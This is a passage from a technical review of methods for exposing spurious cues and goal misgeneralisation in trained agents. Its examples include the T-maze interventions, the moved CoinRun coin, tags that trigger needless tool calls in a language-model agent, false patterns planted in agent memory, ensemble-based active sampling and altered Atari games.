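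Both procedures need inputs that can be switched separately, which a camera image does not provide. For the games, another network therefore first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. With test runs, the policy then matched its uncontaminated counterpart in Pong and UpNDown. When the researchers redrew Pong frames with random values for the numbers the procedure had rejected, the printed digit changed but the ball and paddles did not, so the procedure had rejected the right numbers. Deliberately mixing MountainCar's inputs together lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with test runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Pfrommer and colleagues later removed the need for an expert or a reward by varying the state in which each demonstration starts. They prove that their method never masks a true cause under certain assumptions, and they demonstrate the method on two small control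 tasks.

### Moving the reward, then changing the floor

A simpler experiment shows what a tester can learn without access to the network. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes two agents in a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor and a reward pill at the end of one arm. Agent A trained in mazes where the floor type always indicated which arm held the pill, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor type and pill position. In mazes like those A trained in, both agents found the pill almost every time.

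The testers then moved the pill at random while leaving the floor alone, and in a separate test set the floor at random. From 1,000 runs they estimated these probabilities:

| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left, nothing changed | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the tester puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the tester puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
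| Goes left when the tester sets one floor type | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Goes right when the tester sets the other floor type | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Moving the pill from right to left raised agent A's chance of going left from 0.527 to 0.536, less than one percentage point. Changing the floor raised it by about 98 points. For agent B, moving the pill had an effect of about 99 points and changing the floor had an effect of about one point.

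The figures for the moved pill come from a weighted average over the two floors:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f),

where T is the arm the agent chooses, R the pill's position and F the floor. An agent that follows only the floor goes left with probability 1 on one floor and 0 on the other. Each floor occurs half the time, so the result is one half. In the original mazes, a pill on the left occurs with only one of the floors, so observation alone, however long it lasts, supplies just one of the two terms.

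The first of these tests can reveal the fault even if the tester doesn't suspect the floor. The tester moves the pill and keeps everything else fixed. This requires knowing that the pill's position is the cause, but anyone who can mark an action right or wrong already knows that. Agent A doesn't respond to the pill's new position, which reveals the fault. Identifying the floor as the source is a separate task, and Déletang and colleagues warn that it can be much harder. The pill has to move by itself, because agent A would have received full marks if the tester had followed the original pattern and changed the floor whenever the pill moved.

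### Agents that go to the usual place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used position as the planted cue. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which relies on rewards rather than an expert's recordings. In the video game CoinRun, the agent dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. After training on 100,000 different levels, the agent played well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin as its example of the problem.

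Success rates are easy to misread in such a test because a coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect it without seeking it. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the small difference. Langosco and colleagues dealt with this problem by calculating how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident.

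Moving the coin also did not show which cue the agent was following. During training the coin lay to the right and next to a wall, so "go right" and "go to the wall" both fitted the behaviour. To separate these explanations, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent kept going right. The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic and the part that chose actions had learned different cues from the same planted correlation, so an evaluator who read only the critic's output would have misjudged the agent's behaviour.

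Agents learned substitutes for the intended goal in other tasks too. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents rewarded for reaching a yellow line were later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and took the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. That choice is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward was consistent with either. In another maze, agents were rewarded for opening chests with keys. They had trained with twice as many chests as keys, and when the proportions were reversed they went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need.

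A little variation in training sometimes stops an agent from relying on a spurious cue. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeats the experiment and finds that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. In the cheese maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped using location as a cue.

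Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that rare exceptions in training may not be enough to rule out a substitute goal. They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the substitute goal there can reduce the agent's reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average can therefore produce this policy when α is no larger than ε, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

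The proposed remedy is also a rule for choosing levels. An adversary looks for levels with the highest regret, or shortfall from the best possible reward, rather than drawing them at random. A mouse that runs to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere has high regret, so the adversary can find the revealing levels without knowing the cue. In the ideal case, this rules out goal misgeneralisation. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods did better than random levels but still sometimes failed. The approach requires that the adversary can reach levels where the two goals diverge and that the reward signal is reliable on those levels.

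An agent that fails a crossed test may just be unable to act competently in an unfamiliar situation. Langosco and colleagues suggest asking whether its trajectory is more probable if it is pursuing a goal or if it is following a fixed rule of movement. They tested this in a small grid world, using trajectories constructed for the purpose. The calculated probability of goal pursuit was above 0.999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong place and 0.07 for paths that wandered. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

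A more practical answer is to record what the agent does when it fails the task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, trained a simulated robot that follows written instructions. During training, it saw one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. When the camera positions were swapped, the basic model never completed the task it was given. It scored 0.73 for carrying out the kind of task previously paired with that view, on a scale where zero means no such substitution. The success rate alone would not have shown whether the model was doing this or was just confused by the view. Kim and colleagues' training method, which teaches the model to predict how a task will unfold while disregarding the viewpoint, raised success to 0.58 and cut the substitution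 score to 0.05.

### Tags that trigger a web search

A planted cue can change an intermediate step in a language-model agent's work without changing its final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematical ones. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward for a correct final answer. Factual questions usually call for a search and mathematical ones for code.

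In each training run, the researchers added one tag to all questions of one kind. Three tags were loosely related to searching: a line that looked like a web index label, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer markers, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. Three others suggested programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the first line of a Python script, and the word "code" in brackets. None carried any information about whether a question needed a tool.

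For the test, every question appeared once with the tag and once without it, which gives the cue effect directly. On mathematical questions, any rise in searching is needless. The search tags, planted on factual questions, had these effects on two sets of mathematical problems, DeepMath and the easier GSM8K (all figures are percentages):

| Tag and test set | Search rate with tag | Search rate without | Correct with tag | Correct without |
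|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index, GSM8K | 40.1 | 0.9 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Web index, DeepMath | 22.6 | 2.7 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Reference, GSM8K | 21.3 | 1.2 | 86.4 | 89.2 |
| Reference, DeepMath | 9.5 | 1.8 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| Answer format, GSM8K | 9.5 | 0.0 | 81.6 | 93.4 |
| Answer format, DeepMath | 23.4 | 1.7 | 48.8 | 57.4 |

The web-index tag produced the largest rise in search rate, 39.2 percentage points on GSM8K. It raised the rate by only 1.4 points in a model trained without the tag and by 0.1 points in the untrained model, so nearly all of the effect came from the planted correlation.

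Accuracy on those questions fell by only 1.4 points. The agent could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem, so an evaluator who scored only final answers would have had little reason to suspect anything. The answer-format tag reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent, but the lower score would not have revealed the searches. The training reward did not penalise them either. When Yang and colleagues had another model judge each tool call and deducted half a point for every unnecessary one, the rise in needless searches shrank to between 0 and 0.3 points.

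The code tags, planted on the mathematical questions in the same proportions, had no comparable effect. On factual questions from the same source as the training set, the notebook header lowered the rate of Python use by 0.3 points and the "code" tag raised it by 0.7. The script line raised it by 5.2 points, but it also raised it by 4.1 points in a model that had never trained with the tag. Without that comparison, the researchers could have mistaken the model's existing habit for a shortcut it learned from their training.

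Yang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what the agent learned. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but stayed between 45 and 50 per cent on mathematics. They suggest that a tag can become a cue for a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well. But the code tags might also have been weaker cues, so the researchers swapped the two kinds of tag. Search tags on mathematical questions still produced no meaningful rise in Python use. Code tags on factual questions, where the agent had learned to search, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. A strong shortcut apparently needed both a well-learned tool and a tag whose meaning matched that tool.

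The evidence for that conclusion comes from two kinds of question, which also differ in ways other than how well the agent learned them, and from one training run per condition. If the conclusion holds, a tag that doesn't affect the agent now may start to affect it as the agent improves, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test after further training.

The strength of the correlation also mattered. Yang and colleagues varied the share of training questions with the answer-format tag that were factual. Needless searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when the share was 100 per cent, 12.1 at 90 and 11.7 at 80, but by zero at 70 and at most 2.1 at lower shares. Each level had only one run, so the exact position of the drop is uncertain. In the coin game, by contrast, an exception rate of 2 per cent already helped a great deal, so there is no general figure for how many exceptions an agent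 needs.

### False patterns in an agent's memory

The agents described so far picked up their cues in training, but an agent that consults stored records of past tasks can also pick one up after training. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests this with household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping, all in text. It identifies 21,972 pairs of variables in recorded trajectories that were associated although neither caused the other. It then places these pairs in the agents' memory records, leaves the tasks unchanged, and asks questions that invite the agents to rely on the false patterns.

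The pairs are of three types, which the household tasks illustrate:

- *Explicit confounding* has a common cause that appears in the records. When the task is to cool something, agents tend to visit the fridge first, and they also tend to succeed. The correlation between visiting the fridge first and success was 0.62 overall and 0.03 once the type of task was taken into account.
- *Unmeasured confounding* has a common cause that nobody recorded. Well-trained agents may explore a room in a spiral and also succeed more often, but the memory holds no entry for how well trained an agent was.
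- *Collider bias* comes from the selection of records. A run can be short because the agent cooled the object efficiently or because it happened to find the object in a convenient place. If the memory favours short runs, a run without the lucky location was probably an efficient one, and the two factors become linked among the stored runs though they are unrelated overall.

Memory made agents better at their tasks and also more likely to follow the planted patterns. The table below shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B on the household tasks, in percentages. The last three columns show how often the agent reasoned from a false pattern of each type.

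| Memory system | Tasks done correctly | Explicit confounding | Unmeasured confounding | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| A-Mem | 76.3 | 39.5 | 61.8 | 33.2 |
| Mem0 | 63.7 | 44.8 | 68.3 | 37.6 |
| G-Memory | 68.9 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 41.5 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 45.8 |

A-Mem and Mem0 retrieve records by similarity, while G-Memory and AriGraph use a network of linked records. Both methods select records by association, so a system that is good at finding useful records is also good at finding misleading ones. Unmeasured confounding did the most harm in most settings, though not in the long conversations. Accuracy often stayed lower for several steps after an agent retrieved a false pattern.

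The researchers' remedy, CAMEL, subtracts from each record what it shares with others written in the same situation, and gives a lower rank to records whose relevance seems to depend on the situation. On the household tasks, with G-Memory and the model Llama-4, CAMEL cut the first of the three rates from 41.9 to 22.9 per cent, the second from 57.6 to 38.3 per cent, and the third from 34.2 to 15.8 per cent, while accuracy rose from 83.4 to 91.0.

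These rates are weaker evidence than the cue effects in the tool-use experiment. An agent without memory never sees the planted records, so its low rates are partly to be expected. A closer comparison would give the same memory system the same records with the false pattern removed. Some of the questions are also debatable. One asks whether a task will succeed, given that the agent went to the fridge first, and counts "yes" as the spurious answer. But if early fridge visits are correlated with success in the records, "yes" may be a sound prediction, even though the visit doesn't cause success. The error would be to send an agent to the fridge on a task that has nothing to do with cooling. For unmeasured confounding, the researchers could not hold the hidden cause fixed to check their labels, so they used a recorded variable related to it.

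### From planted cues to ordinary training

Planted cues are most useful for judging methods of choosing tests. A researcher can give evaluators the trained agent without revealing the cue, then count how many runs a method needs to expose it. Gupta and colleagues use planted cues in simulated traffic to compare ways of sampling recorded data. Methods should be scored against the cues that crossed tests show the agent relies on, not against the list of planted cues. Yang and colleagues planted six tags, but a method that reported reliance on all six would have been wrong about the three code tags.

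Passing a planted-cue test shows that a method can find cues like the one planted. So far, these have mostly been single features that a researcher can add or remove at will and that correlate nearly perfectly with the right action. A method that finds them can still miss cues that are harder to isolate or that matter only in combination. For example, a tag is easy to delete from a question, but the influence of a town's street layout is harder to remove from a driving scene, and the layout may mislead a car only at certain times of day.

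These experiments also don't show how common spurious cues are in agents that nobody has tampered with. The rise of 39.2 points was measured in a small model after a short training run, with a tag on every factual question, so it can't be used to estimate how often commercial agents search the web needlessly. To estimate that, researchers have to study agents trained on ordinary data, where they don't have a known cue or a clean comparison.

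Evidence from data without planted cues does suggest that the problem is real. De Haan and colleagues report results that Wang and colleagues obtained with policies that drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The printed digit produced the same pattern in Pong. But the recent path contains much more than the previous action, so the comparison doesn't show which part of it misled the policy.

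Robot training data contain similar accidental correlations. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), existing datasets are so fragmented that a task often has its own scene, robot body or camera position, much as in the experiment with the swapped cameras. More data reduces the problem only when it adds the missing variation.

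## Active sampling of recorded trajectories

A fleet of cars records far more driving than anyone can watch, and very little of it helps distinguish a spurious cue from the real cause. *Active sampling* scores each recorded item by how informative it is and draws high-scoring items more often. Gupta and colleagues tested whether this reduces causal confusion, but they used it to select training data rather than test cases. They also knew the spurious cue in all three tasks, and in two they built the test scenarios around it by hand. Their study therefore gives only indirect evidence on whether the same scores could find test cases that reveal spurious correlations.

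The agents learned by *offline reinforcement learning*, which means they trained on a fixed set of recordings and took no actions during training. The recordings consist of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

### How the scores work

Each agent learns a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest value. Gupta and colleagues trained an *ensemble*, a group of networks that each learn Q from the same transitions. Where the recordings don't determine an action's value, the networks' estimates tend to differ, so their spread can serve as a score.

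Comparing Q-values directly would be misleading, because one network's values can all be higher than another's even though both choose the same actions. The score therefore uses the *advantage* of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here V(s) is an average of the Q-values of all actions in the state, with each action b weighted by e^Q(s, b), so that actions with higher Q-values count more. The score is the variance of the advantage across the ensemble. One version scores the recorded action, and another scores the action that the networks currently rank highest.

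Suppose an ensemble of three networks scores two transitions from the traffic-light example. In both, the light is green and the recorded driver drives on, but the neighbouring car brakes in only one.

| Neighbour | Network | Q(drive) | Q(brake) | Advantage of driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Drives on | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.00 |
| Drives on | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Brakes | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1.76 |
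| Brakes | 2 | 7 | 6 | 0.27 |
| Brakes | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.73 |

When the neighbour brakes, network 1 gives driving a weight of 0.12 and braking a weight of 0.88. V is then 4.76, and the advantage of driving is 3 − 4.76 = −1.76.

The variance of the advantage is 0.016 for the transition where the neighbour drives on and 0.687 for the one where it brakes. Dividing each variance by their sum gives sampling probabilities of 2.3 and 97.7 per cent. The raw Q-values for driving have variances of 6.0 and 6.2, which would hardly have separated the two transitions. If two of every 100 transitions were cue-breaking and had the higher advantage variance, and the other 98 had the lower one, the cue-breaking transitions would make up about 47 per cent of a training batch instead of 2 per cent.

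An alternative score is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the current estimate and a target that includes the recorded reward:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ discounts later rewards. If a network assigns driving a value of 3, but the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 6, the error is 3.

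This score comes from Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, who used it for agents that store their experience and learn from it repeatedly. A transition's priority p_i is the size of its error plus a small constant, and the probability of drawing it is

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α.

With α = 0, every transition is equally likely to be sampled. Agents that used these priorities outperformed agents that sampled uniformly on 41 of 49 Atari games.

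Schaul and colleagues also gave less weight to the transitions they drew more often. At full strength, their correction multiplies each update by 1/(N·P(i)), where N is the number of stored transitions, so that every transition again counts equally on average. Gupta and colleagues found that training worked better without the correction. That makes sense for causal confusion, because full correction would restore the original proportions, in which the shortcut is nearly always right.

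The algorithm begins with one pass of uniform sampling, because differences between untrained networks can be a very inaccurate measure of uncertainty. It then scores the whole dataset, normalises the scores, draws a batch and trains on it, and recalculates the scores every few steps.

### A flashing tile in place of brake lights

Traffic-World is a small grid on which the agent queues behind other vehicles, passes a traffic light and drives to a goal. A tile in the top left corner imitates brake lights by flashing yellow whenever the vehicle ahead is stationary or blocked. In most of the 7,000 recorded episodes, the light stays green. In some, it is red while the agent waits behind another vehicle, and it turns red with the agent at the front of the queue in only a couple. Stopping when the tile is yellow and driving when it is grey is therefore the best action at 98 per cent of the data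 points.

Gupta and colleagues built four test scenarios:

| Light | Tile | Position of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Yellow | Clear road ahead |
| Red | Grey | Clear road ahead |
| Turns red for a while when the agent reaches it | Depends on the vehicle ahead | Starts behind traffic |
| Always green | Depends on the vehicle ahead | Starts behind traffic |

An agent that obeys only the tile stops needlessly in the first scenario and runs the red light in the second. The last scenario is the most common in the training data.

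With uniform sampling, agents that saw the tile needed four times as many training steps as agents that did not. With active sampling, agents that saw the tile learned about as fast as agents without it did under uniform sampling. Training with either variance score produced a good policy quickly. With temporal-difference error, results varied widely between training runs, and the average reward stayed below the maximum.

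The researchers averaged reward over the four scenarios, so the results do not show which ones an agent failed. They also did not report results for an agent trained with active sampling but without the tile. Active sampling may speed up learning in general, and the reported results cannot distinguish that from a reduction in causal confusion.

### A maze and a racing game

The Maze experiment separates the two explanations better. It uses the type of maze in which Langosco and colleagues found agents running to the usual corner. The recordings contained 6,000 episodes with the goal at the top right and 200 with the goal at a random location. (The paper's appendix reverses these numbers, which contradicts the main text.)

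Agents trained with active sampling did about as well as those trained with uniform sampling when the goal was at the top right. When the goal was placed randomly, active sampling matched the best reward from uniform sampling in half as many training steps. Since the gain appeared only with random placement, it probably came from less confusion about the goal's location. The agents that got lower rewards with uniform sampling could still reach the top right corner of hard mazes.

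Active sampling mostly sped up training, since both methods eventually reached similar rewards. Uniform sampling also draws the 200 unusual episodes, and they influence training more once the agent makes few errors on the other 6,000. But an engineer might not train for that long. Gupta and colleagues note that the reward would have levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 steps if the test mazes had contained the same mix of goals as the recordings. Stopping there would have left the agent much more confused under uniform sampling than under active sampling.

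For the third task, the researchers printed the agent's previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done. They tried this on 20 Atari games, but causal confusion appeared in only a few. They chose Enduro, a car-racing game, because the printed action consistently slowed learning and lowered the final reward. Active sampling raised the highest reward by about 40 per cent compared with uniform sampling. In a version that needed less computation, the program updated scores only for the transitions it had just drawn. This version reached a slightly lower final reward and took twice as many training steps to do so.

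Gupta and colleagues also trained agents on random subsets of the Enduro recordings, with these rewards:

| Share of recordings | Uniform sampling | Variance, recorded action | Variance, preferred action | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 780 | 560 | 560 |
| 70% | 570 | 850 | 810 | 820 |
| 90% | 660 | 1,000 | 890 | 980 |

All three active methods used 70 per cent of the recordings and outperformed uniform sampling from the full set. How often training uses each recording evidently matters a great deal, and collecting more data in the same proportions may be a poor use of money.

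These results are weaker evidence about spurious cues in particular. Prioritised replay also improved performance on most of the Atari games in the experiments by Schaul and colleagues, which had no printed action. Gupta and colleagues compared their agents with a uniformly sampled agent that never saw the printed action, but not with an actively sampled agent that never saw it, so some of the 40 per cent may come from an advantage that active sampling would have had without the printed action.

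A further experiment varied the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The researchers trained an ensemble of three networks and one of ten on identical batches, chosen using the uncertainty scores of only one ensemble. The small ensemble learned faster when the large one chose the batches, although it still reached a lower reward than the large ensemble, which learned more slowly when the small one chose them. Longer uniform sampling at the start narrowed the gap. More networks therefore gave better uncertainty scores, at least early in training.

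### Using the scores to choose tests

An evaluator could train a new ensemble on the kind of recordings that the agent learned from and use it to score other recordings. The evaluator could then rebuild the highest-scoring situations in a simulator and run the agent in them, without needing to know the cue.

Gupta and colleagues' best evidence for the idea is a check on Traffic-World after one pass of uniform sampling. They looked at transitions in which the tile was yellow but the recorded agent rightly moved forward because there was still space ahead. These transitions were in the 98th percentile of the variance scores. Episodes lasted about 20 to 30 steps, so the 7,000 episodes contained about 140,000 to 210,000 transitions, and the top 2 per cent would be 2,800 to 4,200. That is few enough to run in a simulator but too many for a person to inspect easily. The check covered only one type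 of cue-breaking case and did not include red lights with a grey tile.

Studies of classifiers show a similar effect in *active learning*, in which a program chooses unlabelled examples for people to label. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022), Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues selected the images about which a model was least confident. On the Waterbirds dataset, where 95 per cent of the training birds appeared against their usual background, the method heavily favoured birds on the unusual background. Accuracy on those birds was 25 percentage points higher than with random selection. The method also favoured atypical examples among unedited photographs, where pictures with people usually contained buildings and pictures without people usually contained trees, but overall accuracy rose by only 2 points.

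The benefit depended on *pretraining*, which is earlier training on a large general dataset. Without it, selecting uncertain images either did not help the model or made it worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that bird type and background were much easier to separate in the internal representations of pretrained models, which may explain the difference. The agents in Gupta and colleagues' experiments benefited without such pretraining, but they first made a full pass through thousands of recorded episodes.

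A more recent test found large differences between scores. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labelled examples and added 500 more in batches of 100. On average, this share of each batch broke the spurious correlation:

| Selection method | Cue-breaking examples | Expected number in 500 |
|---|---|---|
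| Random | 3.6% | 18 |
| BADGE (uncertain and varied examples) | 30.0% | 150 |
| Lowest confidence | 35.8% | 179 |
| CoreSet (examples that represent the whole pool) | 54.4% | 272 |

An increase from 18 revealing cases to 272 would be very valuable to an evaluator. But these experiments selected training examples for image and text classifiers, not test scenarios for agents.

They also suggest keeping the tests separate from the agent's training data. Chew and Wang point out that a large network can memorise a few counterexamples and keep using the shortcut everywhere else. A car might drive correctly over an empty crossing from its training recordings and still stop at every other empty crossing. Their training method uses each new batch to test what the model learned from earlier data, instead of just adding it to that data. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on cue-breaking images by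 up to 29.9 points.

The scores apply to single transitions, but a closed-loop test needs a stretch of driving that leads up to the decision. Gupta and colleagues scored whole episodes by giving each one the highest score of any transition in it. They did this because drawing the same transitions repeatedly sometimes made value estimates grow out of control, and the change made training much more stable. An evaluator could use the same rule to pick trajectories, then look for the cue around the highest-scoring transition.

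### When a high score is only noise

A transition can also have a high temporal-difference error because its outcome is unpredictable. For example, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may or may not step out, so even a perfect estimate of the average outcome is wrong each time.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee et al., 2025) demonstrated the problem with five choices whose rewards all averaged 2 but had standard deviations ranging from 0.1 to 2.1. Sampling by temporal-difference error kept returning to the noisy choices, although the learner would have learned more from additional samples of the predictable ones. In a grid world with random rewards near the start, it also drew too many transitions from that area.

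Their remedy divides the average squared error into D + E + N. D is the squared distance between the ensemble's average estimate and the target, E is the variance between the networks, and N is the variation in outcomes that no amount of learning can remove. The priority is then

p = ½ log(1 + (D + E)/N).

Suppose two transitions both have a D + E of 0.5. If N is 0.1 for one and 5 for the other, their priorities are 0.90 and 0.05, so the predictable transition has nearly 19 times the priority. Across 57 Atari games, this rule achieved a higher median score than prioritizing by temporal-difference error.

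Gupta and colleagues left noisy rewards and transitions to future work, so their experiments do not show how well their scores would work in unpredictable traffic. The later results suggest that an evaluator who picks only the cases with the largest errors may get many accidents that no policy could have predicted.

### When the whole ensemble uses the same shortcut

A more serious problem for test selection is that all the networks may have learned the same spurious cue. Suppose all three networks in the worked example copy the neighbouring car, so that when it brakes they assign 3 to driving and 5 to braking. Each then gives driving an advantage of −1.76, so the variance is zero and the transition that would reveal the fault never enters a batch.

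*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives good reason to expect such agreement. Each training image in one experiment joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half could be used to sort the images. The networks used the simpler digits and ignored the photographs, and combining several networks did not solve the problem. Shah and colleagues also warn that such a network can remain highly confident when the more complex features contradict the simple one, so selecting cases by low confidence could miss the same ones.

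An agent's own uncertainty can be equally uninformative. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024), agents in the coin game could ask a supervisor for help. Asking for help improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, moving the coin would not itself make the agent uncertain.

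The distance D in the formula by Carrasco-Davis and colleagues partly solves this problem. They included it because networks that all make the same estimate have no variance between them, even if the estimate is far from the target. In the traffic example, the recorded driver went through the green light without trouble, so D could reveal that all three networks undervalued driving. However, the target also includes the networks' own estimate for the next state, which may be wrong for the same reason.

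For a scenario that nobody has run, there is no recorded outcome and therefore no D. An evaluator could obtain one by running the scenario, but that uses up the budget that the score should save. (Methods that choose each new test from earlier results can learn from such outcomes as they go.)

Scores that aim for broad coverage do not need the networks to disagree, which may be why CoreSet found the most cue-breaking examples in Chew and Wang's experiments. But if a coverage score compares scenes using an internal representation that omits the relevant object, two scenes that differ only in that object will look the same.

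### Ensembles trained to disagree

Researchers have also tried to keep the members of an ensemble from all learning the same shortcut by training them to give different answers. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains the models to fit the labelled data but to disagree on data outside the training distribution. Each model may still be confidently wrong on that data, but their different answers make the ensemble uncertain.

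In the traffic light example, one model might learn to follow the light and another to follow the neighbouring car. The two models would then disagree on the cue-breaking cases, and the evaluator would not need to list the two rules beforehand.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) tests a similar method on a version of Waterbirds in which every labelled training image shows the bird against its usual background. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached only 34.8 per cent accuracy in its worst group. The method trains two or more prediction heads to disagree on unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used. A few labels from that setting then help determine which head follows the intended rule. An evaluator could skip the labelling step and use the images on which the heads disagree as test cases.

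The method needs unlabelled images in which the cue and the cause do not always occur together. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) varied how often they occurred together. When the cue was right half the time in the unlabelled data, the method from *Diversify and Disambiguate* recovered both the spurious rule and the intended one. Such methods became less able to learn the intended rule as the correlation in the unlabelled data approached its strength in the training data. The *Diversify and Disambiguate* method also failed when the correlation was reversed. An evaluator who does not know the cue cannot check which of these conditions holds, and ordinary driving logs are likely to resemble the training data.

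Generated images could supply some of the missing combinations. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) trained ten models to disagree on images generated by a diffusion model, and found that different models relied on different cues. But average accuracy fell as disagreement increased, so some of the disagreements in such an ensemble may be ordinary errors by its weaker members.

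## Altered tasks for game, robot and software agents

An evaluator who suspects a spurious cue in an ordinarily trained agent can alter the task and compare the agent's behaviour before and after. Three kinds of edit are useful. The table applies them to a car that has stopped at a red light beside a braking neighbour:

| Edit | Example | Car that obeys the light | Car that copies its neighbour |
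|---|---|---|---|
| Change something irrelevant | Repaint the neighbouring car | Still brakes | Still brakes |
| Remove the cue, keep the cause | Take the neighbouring car away | Still brakes | May drive on |
| Change the cause, keep the cue | Turn the light green while the neighbour brakes | Drives on | Still brakes |

Repainting the neighbouring vehicle would show whether a self-driving car had learned to respond to the colour of other vehicles. A car that always brakes would pass the first two tests, so an evaluator also needs an edit after which the car should do something other than brake.

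The main objection to such tests is that an altered task is also unfamiliar. A car that has never approached a traffic light alone might behave oddly the first time, even if it never copied the cars around it. The value of the studies below therefore depends largely on how well they rule out unfamiliarity as the cause.

### Atari games made easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. Its leading example is Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent's.

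In the LazyEnemy variant, the opponent stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. The ball moves as before, so the cause is intact, but the opponent's paddle no longer indicates where the ball is. The game's source code is not public, so the researchers froze the opponent by repeatedly overwriting its position in the console's memory with the previous value.

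A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21. To compare changes across games, Blüml and colleagues first subtract the score of a player that acts at random:

change = [(altered score − random score in altered game) − (original score − random score in original game)] / |original score − random score in original game|.

A random player scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong, which gives these changes:

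| Player | Original Pong | LazyEnemy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN agent | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| PPO agent | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| PPO agent that sees only the objects | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| IMPALA agent | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

DQN, PPO and IMPALA are standard training algorithms. Performance hardly dropped for the IMPALA agent or for a PPO agent whose images had the background removed, so agents trained on ordinary Pong do not always learn the shortcut.

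The researchers chose easier variants because a drop in an agent's score on a harder game might only reflect the extra difficulty. They counted a variant as a simplification if human players did at least as well in it as in the original. To check this, they recruited 160 people online and kept the results of 128, excluding those who stopped playing, did not finish or had technical problems. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games in this part of the study, fell slightly in BankHeist and fell clearly in MsPacman.

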